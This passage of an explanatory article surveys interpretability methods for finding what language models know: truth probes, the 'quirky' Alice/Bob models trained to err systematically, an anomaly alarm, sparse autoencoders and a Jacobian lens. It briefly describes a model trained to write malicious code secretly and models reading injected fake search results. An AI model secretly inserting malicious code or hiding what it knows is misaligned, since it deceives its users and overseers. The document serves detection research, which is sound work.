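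The results also don't show what the models believe. Harmful statements differ from safe ones in tone and social acceptability as well as in truth. Farquhar and colleagues argue that CCS will pick up whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth in this case.

### Truth, or what a person would say

Supervised probes have a related problem when the labels come from people. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that nobody would dispute, which made the labels reliable but left several concepts with exactly the same labels:

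| Statement | True | Widely believed | An expert would call it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | yes |
| Lima is in Egypt | no | no | no |
| Bats are blind | no | yes | no |
| This program is secure (it has a flaw that no one has noticed) | no | yes | yes |

A probe trained on statements like the first two could learn any of the three columns with the same training loss. Adding popular misconceptions, such as the one about bats, separates truth from common belief. But the insecure program can't serve as a training example, because the expert would mislabel it.

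In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center used the name "eliciting latent knowledge" for the general problem of finding out what an AI system knows even when its statements are unreliable and people can't check them. A probe might learn to predict what the labeller would say, and it would then pass every test the labeller can mark. Burns and colleagues point out that Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat this as a worst-case theoretical problem, while they wanted to make progress on current models. Good results on current models therefore don't show that a method would work in the worst case.

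It isn't obvious whether larger models make the problem easier. A more capable model probably represents both the facts and people's mistakes about them more accurately. This gives a probe a better chance of telling the two apart if the training data contains cases where they differ. Otherwise, the probe may be more likely to learn to imitate the labeller accurately.

Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On Chinchilla, the probes did poorly with an ordinary prompt and better when the prompt asked for literal answers free of popular myths, whether or not it attributed the answers to a careful professor. A probe for the model's own knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. The other two models showed less systematic differences between the prompts.

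### From easy questions to hard ones

People can label easy questions, so one practical approach is to train a probe on those and hope that it also works on hard ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models that they had trained to make mistakes. They trained a separate version of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, for each of 12 tasks. Each version learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he considers 21 + 14 = 45 correct.

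For each task, the easiest quarter of the examples counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. Additions were harder if the smaller of the two numbers was larger. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's answers are wrong and the questions are unlike those in the training data. They report how much of the gap between Bob and Alice a probe closes:

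(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUROC of 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and tested on his hard questions. The ceiling, 0.87, comes from a probe trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions.

| Probe | Training questions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones | 72% |
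| Difference in means | Alice's easy ones | 69% |
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy ones | 68% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. When Mallen and colleagues changed only the name, not the difficulty, the same method closed 89% of the gap, so moving to harder questions reduced performance moderately. The last two rows count against unsupervised methods. CCS's great advantage is supposed to be that researchers can train it directly on questions nobody can answer, but here doing so worked far worse than training it on easy questions.

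Probes closed more of the gap when the original model was more capable, on average over tasks and methods. This is some of the best evidence that truth probes become more useful as models improve, because the test requires a probe to contradict the model's output. However, the test covered only eight models from three families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some probes on later layers tracked Bob's answers.

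The experiment leaves the hardest part of the problem open. Alice is always right, so a probe for "what Alice would say" scores as well as a probe for truth. The questions also aren't hard for people, because the researchers needed to know the answers to score the test. Mallen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a model never uses a mechanism that tracks truth, but uses another that happens to give correct answers to every question people can check. A probe trained on those questions could learn this other mechanism without anyone noticing.

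Mallen and colleagues gave the models their quirks by adjusting only a small number of parameters, which might also have left an unusually clear record of the truth. When they trained all the parameters instead, the average share across methods fell slightly, from 56% to 53%. They doubt that a model could keep every character's beliefs available in every context, because the residual stream doesn't have the space.

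Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that needs no examples of bad behaviour. For each question, they listed the outputs of the truth probes at all layers. They computed the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ for Alice's easy questions, and then measured how unusual a new list x was:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and it didn't vary significantly between models. The alarm can catch a kind of error that nobody anticipated, but only if the error changes the outputs of the truth probes, and it doesn't show what has gone wrong.

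### Directions first, names afterwards

Dictionary learning doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It approximates every activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for all activations, and n can be much larger than the hidden width. The strengths f differ from one activation to the next, and most of them are zero. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that finds the directions by minimising

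‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

over the activations for a large amount of ordinary text, with no f below zero. The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers then look at the passages where a direction is strongest and try to work out what they have in common.

A sparse autoencoder could find a concept that nobody had in mind, which a supervised probe can't do. But people, or other models working for them, still have to recognise the concept. Nobody can closely study all of the millions of directions, and a concept that people have no word for may look like noise. The autoencoder also leaves part of each activation unexplained. It is trained to describe activations accurately using few directions, which doesn't guarantee that the model itself uses those directions. Sadiekh and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are hard to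 scale and don't carry over to all model designs, and they prefer probes because probes are quick to train on models of any size.

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic took the names from the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer ℓ, they computed the effect of small changes in the activation h(ℓ) on the activations of the last layer, and averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

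J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) converts it into the format of the last layer. The model's usual final step then scores every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the last layer uses the direction (1, 0) for "bug" and (0, 1) for "done". If the layers between the middle and the last swap the two numbers on average, the lens translates the middle-layer activation (0.2, 3) into (3, 0.2), and the top word is "bug". Without the translation, the top word would be "done". Apart from rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the lens amounts to one linear probe for every token in the vocabulary, with weights that come from the model instead of from labelled examples.

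Researchers can read the lens's highest-scoring words without deciding beforehand what to look for. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". This last case is weaker evidence of discovery because the researchers already knew about the behaviour and could easily recognise the relevant words.

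To test whether the model uses these directions, they also swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish text. When asked, the model said the text was in French. It also reasoned as if it were, giving "Franc" as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the text, it still wrote in Spanish.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) praise the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, call it an important step towards interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

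But according to the same commentary, the small sets of word directions that are strongly active at any one time account for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, so the lens leaves out a lot. For example, models track how many characters a line of text contains, but this count doesn't appear in the lens unless the task calls for it. A supervised probe could find the count if somebody thought to look for it. The lens is also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers.

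Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, but they describe extensions to longer words and phrases. This limit may matter more in larger models. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, so the lens has the same number of word directions however wide the residual stream is. If a larger model uses the extra width for concepts that have no word of their own, the lens can at best approximate them with the nearest words in its vocabulary.
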